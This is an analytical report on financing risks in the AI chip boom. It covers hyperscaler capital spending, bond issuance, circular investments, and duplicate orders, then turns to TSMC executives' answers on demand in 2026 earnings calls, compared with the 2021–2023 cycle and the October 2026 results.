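Supporters of the spending answer that returns come after construction, and they cite the internet as a precedent, ABC News reported in its article on the July sell-off. In the podcast, George Lee of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute gave Covello a similar argument. Lee estimated that independent AI developers had reached in about three years a level of revenue that took the cloud companies 15 to 17. Lee also accepted that the bar was very high. Goldman expected total spending of $7 trillion to $8 trillion, and Lee thought AI would have to create new business to repay it, because taking over existing profits in industries such as advertising would not be enough.

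The internet boom suggests that AI could succeed as a technology even if the companies paying for it lose money. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because they expected traffic to grow even faster than it did. Better equipment meanwhile let each fibre carry far more data, and most of the new fibre lay unused for years. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and later companies used the cheap capacity to build their businesses.

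Suppliers also suffered, which matters more for TSMC. Lee named Cisco and Sun among the companies that profited first from the internet, as chip companies were now doing from AI. Cisco, which made network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory in 2001, and its shares took until December 2025 to return to their 2000 peak. Sun never recovered, and Oracle bought it in 2010 for a small fraction of its former value.

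A long delay in demand would be worse for AI chips than for fibre, which can stay usable in the ground for decades. If a server lasts five years and customers arrive after two, each of the remaining three years has to bring in a third of the server's cost instead of a fifth. That is why critics insist that AI must pay off within years.

In two other respects, the hyperscalers of 2026 were in a better position than the fibre companies of 2000. Customers were using nearly everything the hyperscalers built, and Alphabet said that demand exceeded what it could supply. They also had large profitable businesses to pay for most of the building, whereas many of the fibre companies relied almost entirely on debt and forecasts. An AI bust would therefore be less likely to bankrupt the main buyers of AI chips, but they could still stop ordering.

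### Where the money comes from

Miami Herald (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would reach $755 billion in 2026, roughly 100% of their cash from operations. Paying for all of it from that cash would leave nothing for dividends, share buybacks or debts falling due, so the companies had to raise money elsewhere.

| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Cash from operations, year to March 2026 |
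|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180 billion to $190 billion | $174 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $148.5 billion |

Amazon's free cash flow for the year to March was only $1.2 billion. A quarter later it had become an outflow of $7.6 billion, according to Amazon (2026). But its cash from operations was growing 30% a year, and another year of that growth would bring it to about $193 billion, close to the planned spending.

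In June, Alphabet arranged to sell about $85 billion of new shares, far more than its shortfall of $6 billion to $16 billion. It had also borrowed about $20 billion since March, taking its debt to just over $100 billion. It held $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, so it was not short of money. The share sale looks like preparation for the significant increase in spending that it had told investors to expect in 2027.

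Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga (2026), in *Après-moi, le déluge*, an article for the asset manager Janus Henderson, cite a Barclays estimate that the five hyperscalers would issue about $240 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. (These are bonds that rating agencies consider relatively safe.) Setting that against the $755 billion of spending gives a rough division:

- Bonds: $240 billion, or 32%.
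- Alphabet's new shares: $85 billion, or 11%.
- The companies' own cash and other sources: $430 billion, or 57%.

Some of the bond money will repay old debt or be held as cash, so the companies may be funding a larger share of their spending themselves. Bahure estimates that share at about 60%, down from almost 100% three years earlier. The Barclays figure may be too low, since it dates from May. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) put hyperscalers' bond issues at just over $100 billion in 2025, and Schroders' *Credit Lens July 2026* (2026) reported that big technology companies had already borrowed about twice the previous year's record.

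J.P. Morgan, in a forecast that Donahue and colleagues also cite, expects companies' own cash to cover only about a fifth of $5.5 trillion in spending over the next five years. The forecast includes hyperscalers and other companies, such as data-centre owners with little cash of their own. Investment-grade bonds would supply $2.1 trillion and new shares $400 billion. The remaining $1.9 trillion or so would come from riskier loans and bonds, securities backed by data centres, and private lenders.

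Man Group's warning was mostly about the riskier part of this borrowing. Hedgeweek reported in June that Sriram Reddy and other Man Group executives saw "significant overreach", particularly in high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, where many borrowers were spending more cash than they earned. They compared $400 billion of AI bond supply, plus another $65 billion, with the internet boom's peak of about $85 billion in 2001. The American economy has roughly tripled in dollar terms since then, so the earlier peak would be about $255 billion today. The increase after this adjustment is still large, at about 1.8 times the earlier peak, compared with more than five times before it.

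*The AI Bubble*, a separate Man Group paper by Kedrosky, Wahi and Preston, goes further. It describes "a boom built on leverage, not adoption" and argues that the boom's financing is growing faster than any credible rate of adoption can justify. Its concern about borrowing holds up better than its claim about adoption, which looked weak by mid-2026, when Anthropic's run rate was five times its level at the start of the year.

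By contrast, the asset manager Capital Group argued early in 2026 that most of the large AI spenders had low debt and could probably pay for their projects themselves, and that borrowing merely improved their mix of funding. This argument was more convincing before Amazon's free cash flow almost disappeared and Alphabet sold shares on this scale.

Higher interest rates would do little direct harm to the strongest borrowers. An extra percentage point on $240 billion of new bonds would add $2.4 billion a year in interest, about 0.3% of the five companies' capital spending. Most of the bonds issued in 2025 run for more than five years, so their interest costs are mostly fixed. In the break-even calculation, raising the required return from 10% to 11% lifts the revenue needed from $265 billion to $274 billion, which is a much smaller effect than the difference between a server lasting three years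 and five.

Weaker borrowers are at greater risk. A data-centre developer with no profits has to keep finding new lenders, and if they refuse, it can't build at any interest rate. Lenders were becoming slightly more cautious by July, but there was no credit crunch. In November 2025, technology and industrial companies with a BBB rating, the lowest investment grade, both paid about one percentage point more than the US government to borrow. Donahue and colleagues found that by the end of June this extra cost had risen by about 0.1 percentage points for technology companies and fallen by about the same amount for industrial ones.

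Hyperscalers could also choose to spend less. Covello thought even a slight slowdown in their spending would let them recover some free cash flow, which would probably lift their shares and lower those of chip companies. Covello therefore preferred hyperscalers' shares to chip shares, a reversal of the advice given two years earlier.

### Circular financing

Some chip companies invest in the businesses that buy their chips. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use Nvidia's systems in new data centres. Critics call such arrangements circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue.

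Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the designer's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the designer reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and in return it owns shares in the developer. The $7 billion profit is real only if those shares are worth the $10 billion it paid. If the developer fails, the designer loses both the value of its shares and a large customer.

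TSMC gets its part of the $3 billion in cash either way, but it risks building factories for future orders that don't come. Part of the chip designer's strong demand lasts only as long as the designer is willing to finance its own customers.

The BIS described a wider network of these deals in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* of 28 June. Hyperscalers as well as chip makers take stakes in AI developers and in smaller cloud companies, which commit to buying chips or computing power for years ahead. The BIS estimated that circular deals and similar private arrangements supplied a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue.

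Circular deals can also inflate the investor's profits. Amazon sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it. In the first quarter, Amazon reported net income of $30.3 billion, helped by $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on that investment. Like most of TSMC's Vanguard gain, this was an increase in the value of shares it still held, so it provided no cash to buy servers.

The danger of circular financing depends on how much outside customers eventually pay. A chip maker's investment in an AI developer is an ordinary business risk if companies and individuals then buy the developer's services. Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run rate came mostly from selling such services, and Evans dismissed the idea that the revenue was invented, since that would be securities fraud. But real revenue can still be too small to cover what a developer has promised to spend, and few of these contracts are public.

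The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) overstated the BIS warning. Its headline said that a bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis. The BIS gave both 2008 and the brief panic of March 2020 as examples of rare, large simultaneous falls in shares and corporate bonds, and said that a new one, set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could be "similarly disruptive". The article also linked chip makers' stakes in AI developers to the risk of borrowers pledging the same asset several times. The BIS mentioned that risk after describing data centres that outside firms build and lease to hyperscalers. Those leases often contain exit clauses, so a hyperscaler may be able to leave while the building's owner still owes the debt.

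The BIS also modelled the spending as a contest. If companies believe that only a few of them will dominate the market, each has a reason to outspend its rivals, even though the market doesn't grow in proportion. In the model, the sector's total gain shrinks as spending rises, and can turn into a loss when AI is half as productive as hoped and some financing disappears. The result depends heavily on those assumptions and is not a forecast. In January, the BIS staff paper *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had described the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate.

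### Delays and duplicate orders

Orders for chips can fall suddenly even when people are using more AI than ever, because a processor is useless without a building, electricity and cooling. The BIS reported growing bottlenecks in electricity and grid equipment as well as in advanced chips.

A hyperscaler that installs 100,000 processors a quarter would have 200,000 in storage if a power connection came six months late and deliveries continued. If it then resumed installing at the same rate, it would need no new chips for half a year. Its orders would drop to zero even though it had not changed its plans. The stored chips would also lose value as newer ones came out.

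Duplicate orders make the drop worse. A buyer that needs 100 chips but expects to get only 80% of what it orders will ask for 125. If every buyer does this, orders rise by a quarter even though no one needs more chips. Once supply catches up, the buyers cancel the excess and orders fall by 20%. Buyers that have built up stocks cut back further while they use them. This was part of what happened to Cisco in 2001. TSMC had a milder drop in 2023, when its revenue in New Taiwan dollars fell 4.5%, partly because customers were using up chips they had stockpiled during the pandemic shortage.

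Nobody outside the industry can say how many of the orders in July 2026 were duplicates. Ordering the same chip from two foundries would be difficult because moving a design takes years, and customers who pay TSMC in advance are unlikely to order chips they don't intend to buy. Duplicates are easier to place further down the supply chain. An AI developer can ask three cloud companies to reserve computing capacity for the same project, and each may order servers for it. TSMC tries to guard against this by checking on data centres itself.

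A related concern at the BIS was that companies that fear a shortage sign long contracts for future capacity and remain bound by them if demand disappoints. Such contracts would protect TSMC at first, because customers couldn't easily cancel. But they would also delay any fall in sales until they expired, and by then TSMC would have more factories.

Alex Davis, chief executive of the investment firm Disruptive, warned of a "significant financing crisis" as soon as 2027 or 2028 in the market for data centres that developers build before they have tenants (Fortune, 2025). Davis expected this because the companies building data centres were often not the ones that would use them. Davis is not opposed to AI and recently helped to arrange Nvidia's largest deal. Hyperscalers that build data centres for their own use face much less of this risk.

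### Shortages and AI agents

In July 2026, however, the industry had too few chips and too little memory. Alphabet said its cloud customers had signed contracts worth $462 billion, nearly twice as much as three months earlier. It expected just over half of this to become revenue within two years. That would be more than $115 billion a year, compared with the roughly $80 billion a year that Google Cloud was bringing in at the time. Contracts are better evidence than forecasts, but a total that nearly doubles in one quarter probably includes a few enormous deals, and the revenue from those depends on whether the customers can pay.

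The memory shortage, which SK Hynix thought could last into the next decade, helps TSMC less than it might seem. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. If there isn't enough of it, TSMC's finished processors can't be made into accelerators until more arrives. Higher memory prices also leave hyperscalers with less money for processors.

AI agents are a stronger reason to expect lasting demand. An agent calls on an AI model at each of the many steps in a task, whereas a chatbot may need only one call to answer a question. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Donahue and colleagues observed that customers' bills were rising because their token use was growing faster than the price per token was falling. They thought this was making it easier for cloud companies to earn money from computing, and that the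 main limit was how much computing was available.

AI use alone is a poor guide to chip demand, as Alphabet's figures show. The company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about 330 times as many as two years earlier, but in 2025 it also cut the cost of running its Gemini models by 78%. If costs had fallen that fast in both years, its computing bill would have risen about 16-fold. Many of those tokens also went into free products such as search summaries.

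In June, the same month as Covello's podcast, other Goldman Sachs analysts published a much more optimistic view. Tan (2026), in *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think*, reported that in their most bullish scenario hyperscalers would invest $1.4 trillion in 2027, almost twice the 2026 figure. The analysts relied on growth in cloud contracts and token use. Goldman Sachs also rated TSMC a buy. The Next Web described the bank simply as one of the sceptics, which leaves out this more optimistic research.

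An AI agent's model runs on accelerators, but when the agent searches a database, opens a web page or tests code, most of that work runs on the central processors found in any server. More agents should therefore mean more orders for both kinds of chip. Wedbush and Goldman Sachs expected strong demand of this kind, but their forecasts don't include TSMC's share of the extra business. TSMC makes server processors for AMD and for cloud companies that design their own, such as Amazon and Google, while Intel still makes most of its server chips itself.

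## How TSMC's management answered doubts about demand

Analysts raised several of these doubts with Wei and Huang on the 16 July call. About half of the questions in LSEG's transcript concerned demand or the factories TSMC was building to meet it. Wei answered most of them. He was confident about where demand was heading but gave almost no numbers.

### How long demand will last

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether TSMC would still be short of supply at the end of 2027, even after the extra spending. Wei joked that Hariharan wanted a guarantee. He said he believed demand would be very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip in between.

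This doesn't quite answer the question, because the shortage can end even when demand is very strong if TSMC adds capacity faster than orders grow. Wei came closer to answering it in April, when Hariharan asked much the same thing. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and that he expected supply to stay very tight.

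The possible dip matters more to shareholders than the end date. Suppose demand doubles between 2026 and 2030. It could rise by 19% every year, or it could rise 30% in 2027, fall back to its 2026 level in 2028 and then double in two years. Wei's description fits both paths, but on the second, 23% of TSMC's capacity would be idle in 2028 if the company had built for the 2027 peak. By the earlier estimate, losing even a fifth of its wafers would cut gross profit by 24% to 30%. Goldman Sachs concluded after the call that TSMC could now foresee demand into 2030, which was a more confident claim than Wei had made.

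Wei mainly argued that AI had become a new industry that would affect cars, robots and everything else. He added that the amount TSMC and the cloud companies were investing was enough to make it an important industry. That argument is circular, because the spending shows that the buyers believe in AI, not that they will earn their money back. Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but the closest available test is whether the cloud companies keep raising their budgets and signing long contracts with customers who can pay.

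### How TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts

Hariharan also asked how TSMC decides how much to build. Wei said it assesses demand both bottom-up and top-down. TSMC doesn't publish the details, but in general a bottom-up estimate adds up what each customer expects to need, product by product. A top-down estimate starts from the whole market, such as the amount of AI computing the world will buy in 2029, and works back to the number of wafers TSMC would have to make. In January, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company focused on the overall market to determine the appropriate capacity.

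TSMC needs both estimates because customers' forecasts are unreliable when combined. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to use its own judgement.

Honest forecasts can still add up to too high a total. Suppose the market for AI chips in 2028 will be 100 units, and three chip designers expect to sell 50, 40 and 30. Each forecast is reasonable on its own, but together they come to 120. If TSMC built for 120, a sixth of that capacity would stand idle. This differs from duplicate ordering, because nobody has asked for the same chip twice.

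The top-down estimate would catch this error only if it were independent of the customers, but Wei gets his view of the whole market largely from the cloud companies. Each of them may also expect to win more of the AI business than it will, as companies do in the BIS's model of AI spending as a contest.

Wei did not say how much TSMC reduces its customers' figures, and he admitted that its judgement "might not be correct". The best outside evidence is that TSMC's factories were almost full in the second quarter, so it evidently hadn't built too much up to then. But those factories largely result from decisions made several years earlier, when TSMC was spending about $30 billion a year, so they are a weak test of a decision to spend $62 billion.

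Hariharan had asked whether pressure from competitors also played a part. Wei said TSMC considers the competition every time and called this "number one", though he may have meant only that it comes first among the things TSMC considers. In April he had told Sunny Lin of UBS that TSMC plans its capacity to meet customers' demand and not because of competitors. If TSMC builds a factory partly to keep customers away from Samsung and Intel, the factory is weaker evidence of demand.

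### Why mistakes are expensive

Wei's lead time of more than five years applies to a new technology, and for the A14 node he put it at five to seven years. Adding capacity for an existing node takes less time. Wei said in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

Even with the shorter period, TSMC commits money well before it knows what it will sell. In January Wei said the 2026 budget would contribute almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He was aiming to increase output in 2028 and 2029. Full order books in July 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether the new budget is the right size.

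Small errors in the growth rate also compound over such a period. If TSMC builds for 30% growth a year and demand grows 20%, then after three years:

- Capacity is 1.30³ = 2.20 times its starting level.
- Demand is 1.20³ = 1.73 times its starting level.
- 1.73 ÷ 2.20 = 79%, so about a fifth of the capacity is idle.

Demand would have grown by 73% in that time, which most people would call a boom.

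TSMC can correct part of such a mistake, but it can't undo its spending on machines it has already installed. It can finish a building and delay the machines, which cost much more than the building. It can also move production between nodes, and in 2026 it was converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

Building too little capacity is also a mistake, and at TSMC's margins it may cost more than building too much. In the second quarter, depreciation in production took between NT$14 and NT$15 of every NT$100 of revenue, and other production costs took about NT$18. On those averages, for every NT$100 of revenue a machine could bring in, TSMC loses less than NT$15 if the machine stands idle, but misses out on about NT$68 of gross profit if it needed the machine and didn't buy it. A machine with only a one-in-five chance of being busy would therefore be worth buying. The true break-even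 chance is higher, because new equipment costs more than these averages suggest, with many of TSMC's older machines already fully depreciated, and because idle capacity would push prices down. Even so, a sensible management could approve a large budget while having real doubts about demand.

### Whether the chips end up in storage

Hariharan also worried that chips would sit in storage if data centres were late. Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), so that its chips would not go into inventory.

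Wei did not say how many sites TSMC checks, how many were late or what it does when it finds a late one. TSMC's customer is usually a chip designer such as Nvidia, which can send the processors to another buyer whose building is ready, so one late site does TSMC little harm. In a general shortage of electricity, no other buyer would be ready, and Wei did not discuss that case in July.

Wei had discussed power in January, when Laura Chen of Citi asked about it. One cloud company had told him that it had planned its electricity supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the real bottleneck. Wei said TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and that everything was fine so far.

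The claim about electricity is hard to accept as it stands. Five or six years before January 2026, ChatGPT had not been released, and no cloud company could have planned for the amount of AI computing it was building by 2026. The company that gave this assurance may have reserved power for general growth and then used it for AI. It also wanted more chips from TSMC, so it had a reason to play down other obstacles. By June the BIS was reporting growing bottlenecks in electricity and grid equipment.

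Outsiders can't repeat TSMC's checks, but they can look for unused chips piling up. TSMC's own inventory is a poor guide. It rose from 74 days at the end of 2025 to 87 in June, mainly because 2-nanometre production was starting, according to Huang. Finished chips waiting for a data centre would appear in the accounts of Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud companies. Rising inventories at those companies, together with postponed data-centre openings, would be an early sign of trouble.

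### The size of the shortage

Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% more than TSMC could supply, and that TSMC could close the gap in three or four years. Sanders asked whether the gap was in fact much larger. Wei said he had no number to share, but that the gap was very big.

The size of the shortage would show how far orders could fall before TSMC had wafers it couldn't sell. If demand is 30% above supply, customers could cut their orders by 23% before that happened, and if it is 50% above, they could cut them by 33%. This margin depends on the unfilled orders, however, and those are the easiest to cancel because nobody has made anything yet.

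A larger gap would also take longer to close. If demand grew 30% a year and TSMC's supply 45%, a gap of 40% would close in about three years, in line with what Sanders had assumed. If demand started at twice the supply, closing the gap would take more than six years. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how fast supply was growing and quoted figures from TSMC's technology symposium, including growth of about 70% a year in 2-nanometre capacity from 2026 to 2028. Wei said only that the figure was now bigger.

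Wei's answer to a question about packaging was better evidence of a shortage. Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked about EMIB-T, Intel's method for joining several chips into one package, which competes with TSMC's own. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed the alternative. A company with spare packaging capacity would have little reason to welcome a competitor's. TSMC can still sell the wafers for chips that Intel packages, but it gains from Intel's help only if packaging really is holding its customers back.

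### Large customers and their finances

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked about the risk of depending on a few customers, and suggested that TSMC's five largest were becoming more important than ever. Wei said this was not a concern. He said TSMC was happy that its customers were growing, and that there were many new companies in AI.

New customers make TSMC less vulnerable if one chip designer fails or moves to Samsung. They protect it much less against a fall in AI spending, because most of the designers sell to the same few cloud companies, and some of the new customers are those cloud companies. Wei gave no figure for the top five customers. TSMC's annual accounts partly show how much it depends on its largest customers, because they list, without names, the revenue from each customer that supplies a tenth or more of the total.

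Fontanelli then noted that TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that buy AI computing, and asked whether TSMC would do the same. "So far, no," Wei replied. He said that every company has its own strategy and that TSMC's current way of working with its customers was going smoothly.

TSMC also has a simpler reason not to finance its customers, which Wei did not give. Suppliers finance buyers to get more orders, and TSMC already had more than it could fill. Some customers were even paying in advance to reserve capacity. The words "so far" leave room for a change if orders weaken, when such financing would be most tempting and most dangerous. A loan to a customer, or a stake in one, should appear in TSMC's quarterly accounts.

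### The numbers TSMC withheld

Sanders was not the only analyst to leave without a number.

| Number | Who asked | Answer in July | Last figure from TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital budget for three years | Sunny Lin, UBS | "even more significantly higher" than in the past three years | $100 billion for 2021 to 2023 |
| Growth rate of AI chip revenue | Charlie Chan, Morgan Stanley | stronger than before | mid-to-high fifties per cent a year, 2024 to 2029 |
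| Size of the shortage | Robert Sanders, Deutsche Bank | very big | none |

Huang's answer on capital spending was less informative than it seemed. TSMC spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. With $62 billion planned for 2026, it would exceed that total over the next three-year period even if it spent only $20 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, about a third of the 2026 budget. Repeating the 2026 budget in both years would bring the total to $186 billion. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs had suggested $200 billion, and Huang wouldn't confirm that either.

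In April Huang had also told Lin that revenue should grow faster than capital spending over the next several years, if TSMC did its job right. Under the July plan for 2026, spending grows faster than revenue, by 52% compared with about 40%. One year doesn't disprove his forecast for several years, but it makes the missing budget more important.

With annual growth in the mid-to-high fifties per cent, TSMC's revenue from AI chips would be nine or ten times as large in 2029 as in 2024. Because growth compounds, three more percentage points a year would add about 10% to the 2029 figure. Wei said he couldn't give a new rate because it kept increasing. In April, he told Charles Shi of Needham that TSMC's definition of AI revenue leaves out the central processors that AI agents use, because the company can't tell which server processors go into AI systems.

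TSMC did not update its January forecast either, which was for total revenue to grow nearly 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025 and should grow about 40% in 2026, so it now needs to grow only about 17% a year from 2027 to 2029 to meet that forecast. When Haas Liu of Bank of America asked about sales in the next couple of years, Wei said they would be very good, so investors can't tell whether he expected growth of 17% or 30%.

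Caution is one possible reason management did not disclose a three-year budget or the size of the shortage. From a budget, toolmakers would learn how badly TSMC needs their machines just as they were raising prices, and Samsung and Intel would learn how much capacity to expect. TSMC would also have to explain why if it later spent less than planned. Customers who knew the size of the shortage might order more than they need.

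The other explanation is that TSMC doesn't know. Wei came close to saying so about the growth rate. A precise figure for the shortage may not exist, because it depends on how many of the unfilled orders customers would actually take.

Caution is the more convincing explanation for the capital budget, because TSMC can hardly be building 13 factories in Taiwan, and more in Arizona and Japan, without an internal plan for several years. Uncertainty is more convincing for the growth rate, which TSMC published in January and had no obvious commercial reason to hide in July. Wei presented that uncertainty as entirely good news, but it probably also means that TSMC can't predict exactly when demand will slow down.

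### The warning about consumer products

Wei volunteered one piece of bad news in his prepared remarks, that consumer products were weak, and said TSMC was planning prudently as a result. When Felix Pan of KGI asked whether older nodes were recovering, Wei said that only the parts linked to AI were in short supply, mainly power-management chips and sensors.

This was a change from January, when Lai asked whether higher memory prices would weaken demand in 2027. Wei said TSMC would not be affected, because it mostly supplied chips for expensive phones and PCs, whose buyers care less about price. By April he saw a slightly softer market. Smartphone revenue fell 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, though phone sales usually dip early in the year.

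The warning makes Wei more believable, since he didn't need to give it such prominence. But it carried little risk for him, because high-performance computing had supplied practically all of TSMC's recent growth and investors were not buying the shares for phones. His January answer is more instructive, because he based it on his customers' forecasts and had to retreat from it within six months.

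### The three-year plan of 2021

TSMC had been through a similar discussion in April 2021, when it announced during the pandemic chip shortage that it would invest $100 billion over three years. According to SemiWiki, this was mostly capital spending, starting with $30 billion in 2021, and TSMC would probably exceed it because the company tends to be conservative. OCAC News reported that Wei expected sales to grow 10% to 15% a year from 2020 to 2025.

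In TSMC's *Q1 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), management expected capacity to stay tight all year and spoke of a "multi-year structural megatrend" in 5G and high-performance computing. Huang used similar language in July 2026, citing multi-year structural demand from the megatrends of 5G, AI and high-performance computing. Since TSMC used nearly the same words before a slump, investors can't tell from the words alone whether another one is coming.

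In July 2022 TSMC said the chip industry's downturn had affected it little (Blanchard and Wu, 2022), but by October it had cut its 2022 capital budget from $40–44 billion to about $36 billion. On the third-quarter earnings call, Huang attributed about half of the cut to the outlook for demand and half to late deliveries of machines (*Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2022). Wei said customers were running down their stocks, but he still expected 2023 "to be a growth year for TSMC".

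It wasn't. TSMC (2024) reported that revenue in US dollars fell 8.7% in 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 75.9 | 69.3 | −8.7% |
| Wafers shipped (million) | 15.3 | 12.0 | −21% |
| Gross margin | 59.6% | 54.4% | −5.2 points |
| Depreciation and amortisation (NT$ billion) | 437 | 532 | +22% |
| Free cash flow (NT$ billion) | 528 | 292 | −45% |

Depreciation rose by a fifth in the same year that wafer shipments fell by a fifth, because machines from the boom came into use just as customers stopped needing them. Revenue fell much less than shipments, partly because newer, more expensive wafers made up more of the total. TSMC also quickly cut quarterly capital spending, from $9.9 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $5.2 billion in the fourth. Over the three years it spent about $96 billion, close to the $100 billion it had announced.

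Wei's longer forecasts turned out much better than his forecast for 2023. In October 2022 he expected growth of 15% to 20% a year over the next several years, and revenue grew about 17% a year from 2022 to 2025, even with the fall in 2023. The 2021 forecast of 10% to 15% was too low, as revenue grew about 22% a year. He described the slump at the 7-nanometre node as temporary and expected demand to pick up in the second half of 2023, but the node's fourth-quarter revenue was still about 23% lower than a year earlier.

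In 2022 Wei was right about the long-term trend but wrong about the next twelve months. His July 2026 answer, that demand would stay strong to 2029 or 2030 with perhaps a dip on the way, is consistent with the same thing happening again. Another slump could also hurt TSMC more than the last one. In 2022 high-performance computing and smartphones each brought in about two-fifths of revenue, and during the slump high-performance computing revenue held steady while smartphone revenue fell 8%. By mid-2026 high-performance computing brought in two-thirds of revenue, so the rest of the business could do less to make up for a fall in AI orders.

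### Wei's earlier statements in 2026

Wei had been answering questions about an AI bubble all year.

| 2026 | On how long the boom would last | Forecast for 2026 revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | did not know whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, but AI looked "endless" | close to 30% |
| 16 April | supply to remain very tight | above 30% |
| 4 June | did not know when TSMC's spending would level off | above 30% |
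| 16 July | very strong to 2029 or 2030, with a dip possible | slightly above 40% |

Management gave its most candid answer in January. When Hariharan mentioned worries about a bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous" too, because investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to all the cloud companies to make sure demand was real. He said they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, but he gave only one example, a company whose social media business had gained users. He also said AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%.

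By June, TSMC's chairman sounded more relaxed. At the annual shareholders' meeting, he linked demand to the spread of AI among consumers, companies and governments, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC boss upbeat on outlook*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026) reported that he saw no signs that called for a slowdown and told shareholders who wanted more shares to keep buying.

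Press reports made one of his June remarks sound stronger than it was. Cabili (2026), in *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*, quoted him as saying it would be "a long time" before TSMC could meet customers' demand, but he gave no number of years. The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices* makes clear that he said "very long time" only about fully supplying American customers from factories in the United States. Environmental permits and a lack of construction workers were delaying those factories, so that remark was about building in Arizona as much as about demand.

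Wei's growth forecasts show that he tends to say less than he knows about the current year. On 4 June he repeated April's forecast of more than 30%, and six weeks later he raised it to more than 40%. TSMC's factories were almost full, so it can't have found ten percentage points of extra growth in six weeks. It had probably known about the higher growth for some time and waited for the quarterly results to announce it. But caution about the current year didn't stop TSMC's chief executive from misjudging the year ahead in 2022, when the company was growing by about a third.

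### Access to orders and reasons to sound confident

TSMC's executives have information that no analyst has. They see several years of customers' product plans, and cloud companies ask them directly for capacity. Analysts evidently gave this some weight, because they raised their revenue and earnings forecasts after the call, according to Qasim and Tyagi, even though the higher spending hurt sentiment.

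The executives also have good reasons to sound confident. Talk of strong demand supports the share price, encourages toolmakers to expand and persuades customers to stay in the queue instead of trying Samsung. But TSMC is spending its own money, and managers who privately expected a slump would be foolish to raise the budget by $8 billion, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely. The increase is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, since at TSMC's margins even a doubtful expansion can be worth the risk.

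Wei's reliance on the same sources for all his assurances is a more serious problem than exaggeration. In January, April, June and July he cited customers and, on most of those occasions, the cloud companies behind them, so his four statements are not independent evidence of demand. These companies know what they want to buy in the next year or two, which makes Wei's account of the current shortage probably reliable. But they don't know how much AI will earn them, so they can't be sure they will still want as much in 2029.

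In January, Wei went beyond asking about demand and checked the cloud companies' finances. He concluded that they were "very rich" and in better shape than TSMC. By July, Amazon's free cash flow had disappeared and Alphabet was selling new shares. No analyst on the July call asked Wei whether he had checked again.

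## What the results after July showed

TSMC beat its July revenue forecast, kept its gross margin within the range it had given and raised its growth forecast again. Its shares were still cheaper in early December than on 16 July. Few people had doubted TSMC's orders for 2026, so another good quarter did little to resolve the doubts about AI spending.

### The third quarter against the July guidance

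TSMC published its third-quarter results on 15 October. The table shows them alongside the company's July guidance and the new guidance it issued that day. The quarterly rows compare July's forecast for the third quarter with October's forecast for the fourth.

| | July guidance | Result | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.72 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion |
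| Gross margin | 65% to 67% | 66.4% | 65% to 67% |
| Operating margin | 56% to 58% | 58.7% | 56.5% to 58.5% |
| Revenue growth, 2026 | slightly above 40% | 38.5% in the first nine months | about 44% |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $60–64 billion | $40.64 billion by September | $60–64 billion |

Most of these figures are from Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). The new growth forecast is from 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026), and the new operating margin range is from 황's *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증* (2026).

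Revenue was 2% above the top of TSMC's forecast range. Analysts had raised their forecast to $45.4 billion after the July call, according to S&P Global (2026), and TSMC beat that by 2.9%. The exchange rate had little effect, since TSMC's revenue in Taiwan and US dollars implies an average of NT$31.98 to the US dollar, and the company had assumed NT$32.

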